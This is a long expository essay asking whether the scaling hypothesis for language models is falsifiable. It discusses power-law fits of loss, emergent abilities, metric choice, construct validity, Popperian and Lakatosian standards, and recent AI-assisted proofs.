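# Whether the scaling hypothesis can be falsified: emergent abilities, choice of metric and construct validity in testing language models

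## What the scaling hypothesis says and what it takes to test a hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that a machine-learning system's cognitive ability grows as more computation is used to train it. Researchers apply it mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Critics argue that ability depends more on the design of the learning method than on the amount of computation.

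*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power law of the computation used to train it. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as that error falls. The two philosophers argue that evidence could refute the weak version but not the strong version as it stands. Judging their argument requires some knowledge of how developers train these models and what philosophers mean by refutation.

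### Training a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, a formula compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. This process repeats over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the token the model is trained to predict.

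A language model's loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so a lower loss is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of 10.8. Developers average the loss over text that they kept out of training, since a model could do well on its training text by memorising it. This average is called the held-out loss, or test loss. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens to measure it.

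Compute, the amount of calculation in a training run, depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D. For the largest model in that study, which had 1.5 billion parameters, one pass over the training text takes about 2 × 10^20 operations.

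Because loss is an average, a small change in it can reflect a large change in what a model does. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by Gwern Branwen, describes falling loss in bits per character, another unit for the same quantity. Blind guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2, the sentences start to make sense. Later gains look negligible. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman named Janelle beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the difference. People performing the same task reach about 0.7 bits. Branwen conjectures that eliminating the last fractions of a bit requires most of what people think of as intelligence. This argument concerns what perfect prediction would require and leaves open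 whether training can ever achieve it.

### The power law

The weak hypothesis is an equation:

L = e + A·C^(−k)

Here L is the held-out loss and C is the training compute. The loss can't fall below the constant e, however much compute goes into training, because text is never fully predictable. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent k sets how fast the reducible loss, L − e, shrinks as compute grows.

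A tenfold rise in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−k), which is a cut of 15 per cent if k = 0.07 and 55 per cent if k = 0.35. Each further tenfold rise in compute cuts the remaining reducible loss by the same percentage, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time.

| k | Cut in reducible loss from ten times the compute | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
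| 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.07 | 15% | about 20,000 times |
| 0.35 | 55% | about 7 times |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor is 1.7 and a model has a loss of 2.7. At k = 0.07, ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.55.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into log(L − e) = log A − k·log C, which is a straight line with slope −k. Researchers therefore plot scaling results with both axes logarithmic and look for a straight line. They will see one only if they first subtract the right e from the loss. A plot of the total loss flattens as it nears the floor, even when the law holds exactly.

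### From a regularity to a hypothesis about intelligence

The first broad evidence concerned data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of their datasets. In all four fields, error fell as a power law of the amount of training data, with an exponent of about 0.07 for models that predict words, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech and 0.35 for images. A better network design reduced error at every dataset size but did not change the exponent. The team expected the law to stop holding at both extremes. With very little data a model can only guess, and with enough data its error should level off at a minimum, which none of their real applications had reached.

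The exponents from 0.07 to 0.35 that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite for compute are exponents for data, and the difference matters when testing the law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the form now in common use, in which the loss is a floor plus one term that shrinks with parameters, as N^(−i), and another that shrinks with data, as D^(−j). Compute is proportional to N × D. Dividing a fixed compute budget optimally between parameters and data keeps the two terms in a constant ratio, and the reducible loss then falls as compute to the power −k, where k = ij/(i + j). This k is always smaller than both i and j. If both are 0.3, k is 0.15.

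*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, methods that exploit growing computation repeatedly overtook methods that build in human knowledge. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods won out over systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that building in knowledge helps at first and then holds progress back. The essay generalizes from a handful of well-known cases and does not estimate how much ability a given amount of compute produces.

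Kaplan and colleagues measured how the loss of language models falls with scale. Over models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, they found power-law exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, while the shape of the network made little difference. Their formula lets the loss fall toward zero, although they noted that the trend must level off because language is not perfectly predictable. They calculated that their equations for compute and for data would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the laws had to fail by then.

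They were more careful about ability. They wrote that whether a lower loss brings better performance on useful tasks still needed investigation, and that smooth improvement in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Branwen went further a few months later, after OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. *The Scaling Hypothesis* sets out a "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. Branwen's "weak" version holds that people must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece. This differs from the power law that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin have in mind.

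Scaling laws have since become a planning tool, and Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes their core use as deciding how to divide compute between model size and data. They are still curves fitted to measurements, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

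People who say scaling is "failing" can mean several things. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that an expert panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks that it now costs too much and is running short of fresh, high-quality data. Neither problem contradicts the power law, which can hold even if nobody can afford the next, larger training run. It can also hold while the abilities that people care about stop improving, which would count against only the strong version of the hypothesis. The weak version would be refuted only if the loss itself departed from the curve.

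### Falsifiable claims

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a claim belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. A falsifiable claim may well be true. "It will rain in Leeds tomorrow" is falsifiable because a dry day would contradict it. "Between four and six millimetres will fall in Leeds before noon tomorrow" is more falsifiable because it rules out more. "It will rain in Leeds one day" is not falsifiable, because it could still rain after any number of dry years.

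The contrast is one of logical form. A single counterexample can refute a claim of the form "all A are B", such as "all swans are white", but observations can never finally prove it. The reverse is true of "there is an A somewhere". One sighting would prove that there is a black swan somewhere, but no search can refute it, because the bird may be in a place where nobody has looked yet. Limiting the claim to a place and time can make it refutable. For example, observers can refute "there is a black swan on this lake today" by searching the lake that day.

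Some claims mix the two forms. "Every metal melts at some temperature" looks like a universal law, but a sample that stays solid at 3,000 degrees does not refute it, because the sample might melt at a higher temperature. "For every model there is a larger one with some new ability" has the same structure. By contrast, testing could refute a forecast that a model trained with 10^24 operations will add three-digit numbers correctly nine times in ten. Popper did not dismiss unfalsifiable ideas as nonsense. Such ideas can become testable, as atomism did after two thousand years of speculation.

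Even a falsifiable hypothesis can seldom be tested on its own, because its predictions also depend on auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of the theory. If a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the failure does not show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to knowledge in general in 1951.

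Astronomers met the problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus departed from the orbit they had computed from Newton's theory. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 found Neptune close to its calculated position. When Mercury also departed from its computed orbit, they tried the same repair and looked for a planet closer to the Sun. There was none, and Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Popper held that such a repair is legitimate if it exposes the theory to new tests. The Neptune repair did so because it predicted a planet at a position that observers could check with a telescope.

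Scaling laws also depend on a set of assumptions. The compute law of Kaplan and colleagues applies only if the dataset is large enough, the model is the best size for the compute budget and the batches of training text are small enough. Training also depends on hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each update to the model, which people choose by trial and error. When the word and character models of Hestness and colleagues began to deviate from the power law on larger subsets of the data, the team attributed this to the hyperparameters and searched for better ones. Larger batches and faster learning rates usually removed much of the deviation.

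That repair could be tested, and Lourie and colleagues have since done so systematically on small models. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no power law. With 64 they saw a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. A researcher who had stopped at 4 would have announced a refutation. The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) makes the point more broadly, reporting that smooth scaling appeared only after researchers had cleared a series of bottlenecks in training. The danger is that a failed prediction can always be blamed on the settings. That explanation is credible only if someone then finds better settings and the loss returns to the predicted line.

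### Scores and the abilities behind them

Testing the strong hypothesis requires a further assumption, because a model's abilities can't be measured directly, as its loss can. Researchers need a metric, a rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 579 and the model writes 578. A metric that gives credit only for the whole answer scores this as zero, while one that counts correct digits scores it as two thirds. The choice of metric can change the shape of a trend as well as its level. Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.31 for image classifiers when only the first guess counted, and 0.49 for the same classifiers when any of the first five could be right.

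A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric, used to compare models. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, is a widely used example. Most readers of a benchmark score are interested in a construct, an attribute such as reasoning ability that they cannot observe directly and have to infer from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct that its users say it measures. If the exam questions appeared in a model's training text, the model may score highly by recall, and the score is then poor evidence of reasoning.

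Construct validity is therefore one of the auxiliary assumptions. A defender of the strong hypothesis can blame the test when a predicted ability fails to appear, and a sceptic can blame it when the ability does appear. The weak hypothesis avoids this difficulty because it is a claim about held-out loss itself.

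## The argument that the strong scaling hypothesis cannot be falsified

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that people care about loss mainly because they expect ability to follow from it. The abilities that advocates expect are emergent, which the two philosophers take to mean sudden and hard to forecast. But a claim that new abilities will arrive, with no indication of which ones or when, is compatible with every possible experimental result.

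Rushing and Gomez-Lavin deposited the paper, a conference manuscript, in a philosophy of science archive in June 2024 and have not revised it there since. Rushing's publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, includes later journal articles but no journal version of this paper, and there appears to be no published reply. Most of the writing that bears on the paper's argument is about other topics.

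### From lower loss to greater ability

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the idea that connects loss with ability the "compression hypothesis". It starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. If the model gives a token the probability p, a computer can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A million characters therefore take up 250 kilobytes at a loss of 2 bits per character, and 125 kilobytes at a loss of 1 bit.

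A model needs more than a good memory to predict text it has never seen. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and a model that had memorised some of the answers would need to learn to add and carry to get the rest right. Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes how training might lead a model from memorising answers to learning a general method. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need, so memorising takes less space at first. As the training text supplies more sums, memorising them takes more space, and eventually the general method takes less. Branwen suggests that the switch may be abrupt.

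Advocates extend this reasoning from sums to everything that people write about. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote a 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". On this view, a model that predicts the dialogue in a novel well must have some grasp of what the characters want.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think that this extension needs more support. Learning theory offers guarantees that a sufficiently simple rule which fits the training data will also do well on new data. But "simple" has a technical meaning here, and one measure of it is the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that a family of rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. The family sin(ωx) has only one adjustable number, ω, but its VC dimension is infinite, so counting a model's parameters is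 a poor way to judge its simplicity. The mathematics also doesn't imply that the simplest successful rule is a simulation of the world. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin do cite evidence on the other side, that language models can form an internal representation of the board in the game Othello, which affects the moves they choose. But there is little research on whether models become simpler in the relevant sense as they train.

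Even if the compression hypothesis is true, it does not predict the order in which a model will learn the regularities in its training text, or the loss at which it will learn any one of them. For example, arithmetic and chess notation each make up a tiny share of what people write, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect competence in one before the other.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

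Wei and colleagues (2022), who introduced the term "emergent abilities" to the study of language models, defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find this definition too broad because it would make every human ability emergent. Children, for example, take several years to get from single syllables to conversation. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore adopt two stricter criteria from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who argue that emergence is mostly an artefact of the metric. An emergent ability must be sharp, going from almost undetectable to nearly perfect with little in between, and unpredictable, so that it is hard to tell in advance at what scale the jump will come.

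The claim that abilities appear sharply can be tested, because a gradual rise in the score would contradict it. The difficulty comes from the claim that they appear unpredictably, which the two philosophers call "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". They argue that if the hypothesis includes unpredictability, researchers can test little except the premise that larger models may lead to new abilities. Nothing could refute that premise, they argue, because a still larger model might always have a new ability, and a model might also have an ability that nobody thought to look for.

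They contrast this with emergence in cognitive science. In 2010 the psychologist James McClelland argued that many mental abilities, from knowledge of words to decision-making, emerge from large numbers of simple processing units, none of which has the ability. This account also allows for sudden jumps, but McClelland begins with abilities that people plainly have and asks what produces them. A rival school explains the same abilities by rules that operate on symbols. Psychologists can compare both accounts with what children and adults do, so either could be shown to be wrong.

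The contrast fairly describes how people often argue for scaling, but it is less clear that machine learning lacks a fixed set of targets. Translation, arithmetic and programming were research goals long before any language model could do them, though researchers had no estimate of the scale at which models would learn each one.

### Whether unpredictability belongs to the hypothesis

A theory can include unpredictable events and still be easy to test. According to quantum theory, nobody can ever predict when a given radium atom will decay. But the theory of radioactive decay includes a rate: half of any sample of radium-226 decays in about 1,600 years, and a sample that decayed twice as fast would refute that figure. The strong scaling hypothesis could include a rate too. For example, someone might claim that of a hundred tasks on which current models do no better than chance, models trained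 with ten times the compute will master at least ten. If those models mastered only three, the claim would be false, even though it doesn't specify which tasks they will master.

Taken literally, the unpredictability clause can be refuted. If a laboratory correctly forecasts the scale at which an ability will appear, the ability was predictable, and a hypothesis that called it unpredictable is false. It would be odd for a successful forecast to refute the hypothesis, since that is the evidence advocates of scaling would most like to have. This suggests that they don't mean unpredictability to be part of the claim.

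The wording used by Wei and colleagues, which *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes, is also narrower than the version that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin attack. It concerns abilities that people could not have predicted directly by extrapolating a scaling law from small models. This is a limit of one forecasting method, and better data might be enough to overcome it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that the early studies of emergence compared very few models. With only five models spread across many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump. The paper used many more models and found smooth S-shaped curves on tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, so the apparent jump on those tasks came from a shortage of data points.

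*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that it is probably impossible to predict a model's abilities without training the model. The paper tentatively compares training with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules, whose state after a given number of steps can be impossible to find without running every step. The philosopher Mark Bedau named this "weak emergence" in 1997. The comparison doesn't show that abilities are unpredictable, because weak emergence only rules out a short cut from the underlying rules to the outcome. People may still find regularities by observation, as Kaplan and colleagues did when they extrapolated loss, which comes out of the same intractable training process.

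So calling an ability unpredictable is better understood as saying that people could not forecast it at the time. This removes one of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's premises but leaves another, because a hypothesis can fail to specify any ability or scale without claiming that it is impossible to specify them.

### Filling in the blanks

Branwen's essay contains one forecast that is more specific than most. Judging by eye from GPT-3's results, Branwen estimated that benchmarks such as WinoGrande would "fall" by the time models reached ten trillion parameters. Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a gap and two nouns that might fill it, and choosing correctly usually takes some common sense. Guessing gives a score of about 50 per cent. The forecast includes an ability and a scale but no score that would count as success. The table adds an illustrative threshold of 90 per cent and shows why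 a test needs all three.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Some new ability will appear at some scale | None |
| Models will solve WinoGrande at some scale | None, because a larger model might succeed |
| Some new ability will appear by ten trillion parameters | None in practice, because nobody can test for every possible ability |
| Models will solve WinoGrande by ten trillion parameters | A very low score, though people could argue over a score of 80 per cent |
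| A model with ten trillion parameters will answer at least 90 per cent of WinoGrande questions correctly | Any score below 90 per cent |

A careful forecaster would also specify the amount of training text and the wording of the prompts. Branwen attributes some of GPT-3's weak benchmark results to bad prompts and to how the model splits text into tokens. That may be right, but someone could explain any failure that way.

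Rushing and Gomez-Lavin could fairly reply that a score of 70 per cent would refute the forecast in the last row but not the strong scaling hypothesis, because the forecast doesn't follow from the hypothesis. Branwen could have kept the hypothesis and blamed the extrapolation. To make the hypothesis itself falsifiable, its advocates would need a general rule that yields such forecasts, for example a formula that converts a model's loss into its score on a given task. A run of failed forecasts would then count against both the rule and the claim that ability follows from loss.

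### The claim in Branwen's essay

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin do not cite Branwen, and their "strong scaling hypothesis" differs from the one in Branwen's 2020 essay. Branwen expects more sophisticated behaviour to emerge in larger networks because it is the easiest way for them to do well on all their tasks and data. This does not require the behaviour to be sudden or unpredictable.

Elsewhere in the essay, Branwen asks what larger models would learn, answers "I don't know", and adds that nobody else seems to know either. The same passage forecasts that loss would drop from about 1.73 for GPT-3 to about 1.24 with a thousand times the compute. So Branwen had a formula for loss but nothing comparable for ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin complain of this imbalance, but Branwen treats it as a gap in what people know, not as a defining feature of emergence.

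Even so, Branwen's version is hard to refute. It gives no scale for measuring "ever more sophisticated" behaviour. It also applies only once researchers have found an architecture that scales, so if a network stops improving, an advocate can blame the architecture. Branwen partly recognised this problem, writing that before GPT-3 the case for pretraining, the initial training on text prediction, was "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction".

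But the essay also describes what failure would look like. A model's loss might keep falling while it absorbed more facts and surface patterns but got no better at abstract reasoning. Or its performance might level off at a poor standard however large it became. If researchers saw either outcome while compute rose a thousandfold, it would count heavily against the strong hypothesis, though it would not strictly contradict it.

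Popper faced a similar difficulty with probability, since no run of heads, however long, strictly contradicts the claim that a coin is fair. He proposed a methodological rule that scientists treat sufficiently improbable results as ruled out. Branwen's essay contains no such rule, but advocates of scaling could adopt one. They could agree, for example, that the hypothesis has failed if a thousandfold increase in compute brings no improvement on a set of reasoning tests chosen beforehand.

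Branwen makes the same demand of sceptics, asking what specific task and number would change their minds. The question is reasonable. The claim "No amount of scaling will produce general intelligence" is falsifiable in principle, because a single counterexample would refute it, but in practice only if its defenders say beforehand what they would accept as general intelligence.

### Lakatos's standard

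Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, thought that scientists are often right to keep a theory after a failed prediction. He therefore judged whole research programmes, meaning series of theories that share a hard core. Members of a programme protect the core by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025), a paper on quantum physics, applies Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes. The adjustments in a degenerating programme only protect the theory, while those in a progressive one lead to new predictions that observation confirms, as when astronomers found Neptune.

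Scaling looks much like a research programme in this sense. Its hard core is the belief that more computation brings more ability. In *An AI rumor you won’t want to miss*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the company's early confidence that deep learning would keep improving with scale as a "religious level belief". Marcus means this as a criticism, and replies that scaling laws are not physical laws. Lakatos would have accepted the stubbornness itself and asked what the programme had predicted.

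The hypothesis had predicted a good deal about loss. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and its loss continued the trend that Kaplan and colleagues had measured on much smaller models. This prediction was risky, since even Branwen, who was sympathetic to scaling, had expected the curve to bend by about 100 billion parameters.

The record of predicting abilities is weaker. GPT-3's most striking ability was picking up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that this would happen at that size. Lakatos gave credit for facts that a programme predicts, but people discovered this one after training the model. Advocates deserve some credit for expecting, in general terms, that larger networks would do new things, because many prominent researchers expected the opposite. Lakatos also compared programmes with their rivals,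 and Branwen complains that the experts who forecast failure in the mid-2010s offered no numbers either.

Scaling as a programme therefore fares better by Lakatos's standard than by Popper's. The strong hypothesis benefits less, because the precise predictions that came true were about loss.

### The widening of "scale"

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used "scale" to mean the parameters, text and computation that go into pretraining. Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. They have also scaled up the computation a model uses to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

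*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats the gains from answer-time computation as equivalent to the earlier gains from training. It gives OpenAI's o series and DeepSeek's R series as examples, and cites models that beat people with doctorates on some science benchmarks. It says new abilities appear past a threshold in either kind of computation, but calls their exact nature unpredictable. The wider claim therefore keeps the unpredictability that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object to.

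Some critics see this widening as a retreat. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus recalls that he began campaigning in 2022 against the idea that simply scaling language models would lead to general intelligence, an idea he considers finished. If laboratories turned to other methods because pretraining was not enough, calling those methods "scaling" obscures a failed prediction.

The early texts support this only in part. Sutton's 2019 essay was about search as well as learning, and a chess program that searches through positions uses computation at answer time. In 2020 Branwen already imagined a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3, trained on video, photographs and robotics data as well as text. It would be the core of an agent that would plan and learn by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, including coding. People who thought text prediction alone would be enough have had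 to change their view, but those who thought general methods would keep improving with more computation have not.

The extension is a problem for the strong hypothesis as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define it, because they tie new abilities to falling loss. Developers use reinforcement learning to get more correct answers, and it need not lower the loss on held-out text. A longer chain of reasoning doesn't change the model's parameters. Abilities gained in these ways are poor evidence that ability follows from loss, and the compression hypothesis doesn't explain them without further argument. The wider claim is a new hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

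*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) draws on Popper to criticise narrow, ad hoc explanations devised to fit one surprising result, and to recommend broad theories that further results could refute. The claim about answer-time computation does well by this standard because it implies that the same model will score higher when it can write ten times as many tokens of reasoning, which anyone with access to the model can check.

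But the extension also lets an advocate credit any improvement to whichever kind of computation increased and blame any stall on whichever did not. A forecast prevents this only if it specifies the amount of each. *The scaling hypothesis: evidence for and against*, a set of online notes, could widen this loophole by proposing that capability scales with "effectively-used compute, not raw compute". This claim is testable if people measure effective compute independently, for instance by how much raw compute an older method would need to reach the same loss, but it is true by definition if effective compute just means whatever computation improved the model.

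### Claims that models reason or discover

Mossel (2026), a mathematician, makes a similar argument about reports of language models reasoning their way to new science. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* argues that these reports fail Popper's standard because outsiders cannot tell whether a model worked out a result or retrieved it from its training data. Mossel first posted the paper in January 2026 as *The Refutability Gap* and revised it in June.

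Mossel gives several reasons. Companies keep most training data private, and even in public data a result might be hidden in another language or formulation. Companies also keep updating their models, so a later team may not be able to repeat the experiment. Few reports include the full conversation, so readers can't be sure how much the human contributed. Researchers also rarely publish failed attempts, so the successes look more typical than they are. Mossel proposes that anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system should release the training code, the training data, the model and the complete transcript. IBM's Granite models already meet the first three conditions.

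Mossel's complaint differs in kind from Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's, because the obstacle is a lack of access to the training data, which disclosure would remove. A single document could refute the claim that a theorem was not in the training data, but nobody can refute the opposing claim, that there must be a source somewhere in the data, while the data stay closed. Mossel's own examples also show critics making progress without access to the data. DeepMind reported in 2022 that its AlphaTensor system had discovered new ways to multiply matrices, and two mathematicians then found some of them with standard search methods. When another system produced 2.2 million supposedly new crystal structures, chemists showed that many were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds.

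Mathematical proofs from 2026 are a good test of the charge because many are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

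Confirming such a proof doesn't require running Claude again, so changes to the model don't affect whether the proof is correct. Claude also could not have simply retrieved the whole argument, because mathematicians had been looking for one for 167 years. This is strong evidence against the view that language models only reproduce other people's work. They might still combine other people's ideas without credit, and Lean cannot detect that or establish who had an idea first. This issue came up in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, with a full Lean proof. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about his dealings with OpenAI and about progress made with Alpöge, which built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started.

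Mossel's request for transcripts is also still valid. Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards the right one, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. Human guidance mattered less in May, when an OpenAI model solved another famous open problem in one attempt. Quanta's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that result but still describes the science of AI reasoning as far from settled.

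The Riemann proof is less open to the worry that companies might publicise only the problems that happened to be easy for their models and leave failures unreported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had singled out this problem in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. They had specified an ability but no scale, as in the second row of the table, so one success was enough to fulfil their expectation but no failure could have refuted it. The timing still came as a surprise. Yudkowsky notes that a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in 2035.

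The proof's implications for scaling are less clear. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude, asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, failed but produced a lesser new result along the way. The success three months later might be due to more training compute, more reinforcement learning, a longer search or Alpöge's guidance. Only some of these would support the strong scaling hypothesis, and the Lean code can't be used to tell which were responsible because it contains the finished argument but no record of how it was found.

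## Whether the power law for loss can be falsified in practice

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak scaling hypothesis "easily falsifiable", because held-out loss either fits a power law of training compute or it doesn't. They say the hypothesis would fail if loss stopped falling as compute grew, the "flattening" that many sceptics expect. This is right in principle, but in practice researchers have to choose a formula, fit it to a limited number of expensive training runs, and check that each run was done well. A mistake at any of these steps can hide a failure of the law or make the law appear to fail when it holds.

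### What a loosely stated exponent rules out

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give the exponent as a range, from 0.07 to 0.35 in one passage and from 0.1 to 0.35 in another. Taken literally, both ranges had been refuted before they wrote, because Kaplan and colleagues, whose study they cite as evidence for the law, had found a compute exponent of 0.050. The range comes from Hestness and colleagues and concerns training data, not compute. Even the language models in that study, with exponents of 0.066 for words and about 0.094 for characters, fall outside the second range.

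Nobody treats the disagreement between Kaplan and colleagues' exponent and later ones as a refutation of the power law. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the total loss. Later studies fit one to the reducible loss, the part above the floor, and get an exponent of about 0.15 for compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out that the different choice of loss accounts for the apparent disagreement.

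Even a loose range for k rules out many results. If the law holds, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10^(−k) times the previous drop. For k between 0.07 and 0.35, each drop must be between 45 and 85 per cent of the one before. Successive drops of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.03 would contradict the law, as would drops that grew. The test doesn't require knowing the floor, since subtracting one loss from another removes it.

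### Two curves that agree at first

An invented example shows how accurate the measurements have to be. Suppose the true loss is 1.7 + 2·C^(−0.15), where C is compute in arbitrary units. A researcher trains models with 1 and 10 units and fits a power law without a floor to the two results. The fitted exponent is 0.075, half the true one.

| Compute | True loss | Prediction without a floor | Gap |
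|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 2.62 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.41 | 2.21 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 2.20 | 1.86 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 2.06 | 1.57 | 0.49 |

At 100 units the curves differ by 3 per cent. The predicted loss there is the second loss squared, divided by the first, so an error of 1 per cent in the second measurement shifts the prediction by 2 per cent. For the gap to be twice its standard error, each of the three losses needs a standard error of no more than about 0.6 per cent, or 0.02 in absolute terms. At 1,000 units a standard error of about 1.2 per cent is enough, but the extra run takes ten times as much compute.

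Refitting makes the wrong curve harder to reject. When fitted to the first four results, the best power law without a floor has an exponent of 0.062 and misses each result by only about 1.4 per cent. If the measurement error were at least that large, the researcher would have little reason to doubt the curve. At a million units, however, it predicts a loss of 1.55, when the true loss is 1.95.

The true curve also flattens throughout, with successive drops in loss of 0.58, 0.41, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.15. A researcher who had left out the floor would conclude that scaling was failing, although the loss followed a power law exactly. Flattening counts against the weak hypothesis only when it is faster than a power law with a floor allows, for instance if the fourth drop were 0.05 instead of 0.21.

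### Kaplan against Hoffmann

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), from DeepMind, contradicted Kaplan and colleagues about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a thousand times the compute calls for about 155 times the parameters and only 6.5 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.50, which calls for about 32 times as much of each. They supported this by training Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion parameters, which outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. By then the earlier rule had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

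Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the size of each update during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and several others. They used more than 900 training runs on two datasets, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.88, the value before a correction for batch size, and then changed one part of the method at a time.

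| Method | Exponent, OpenWebText2 data | Exponent, RefinedWeb data |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also shrinking the updates to suit each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings for each model size instead of shrinking the updates | 0.52 | 0.50 |

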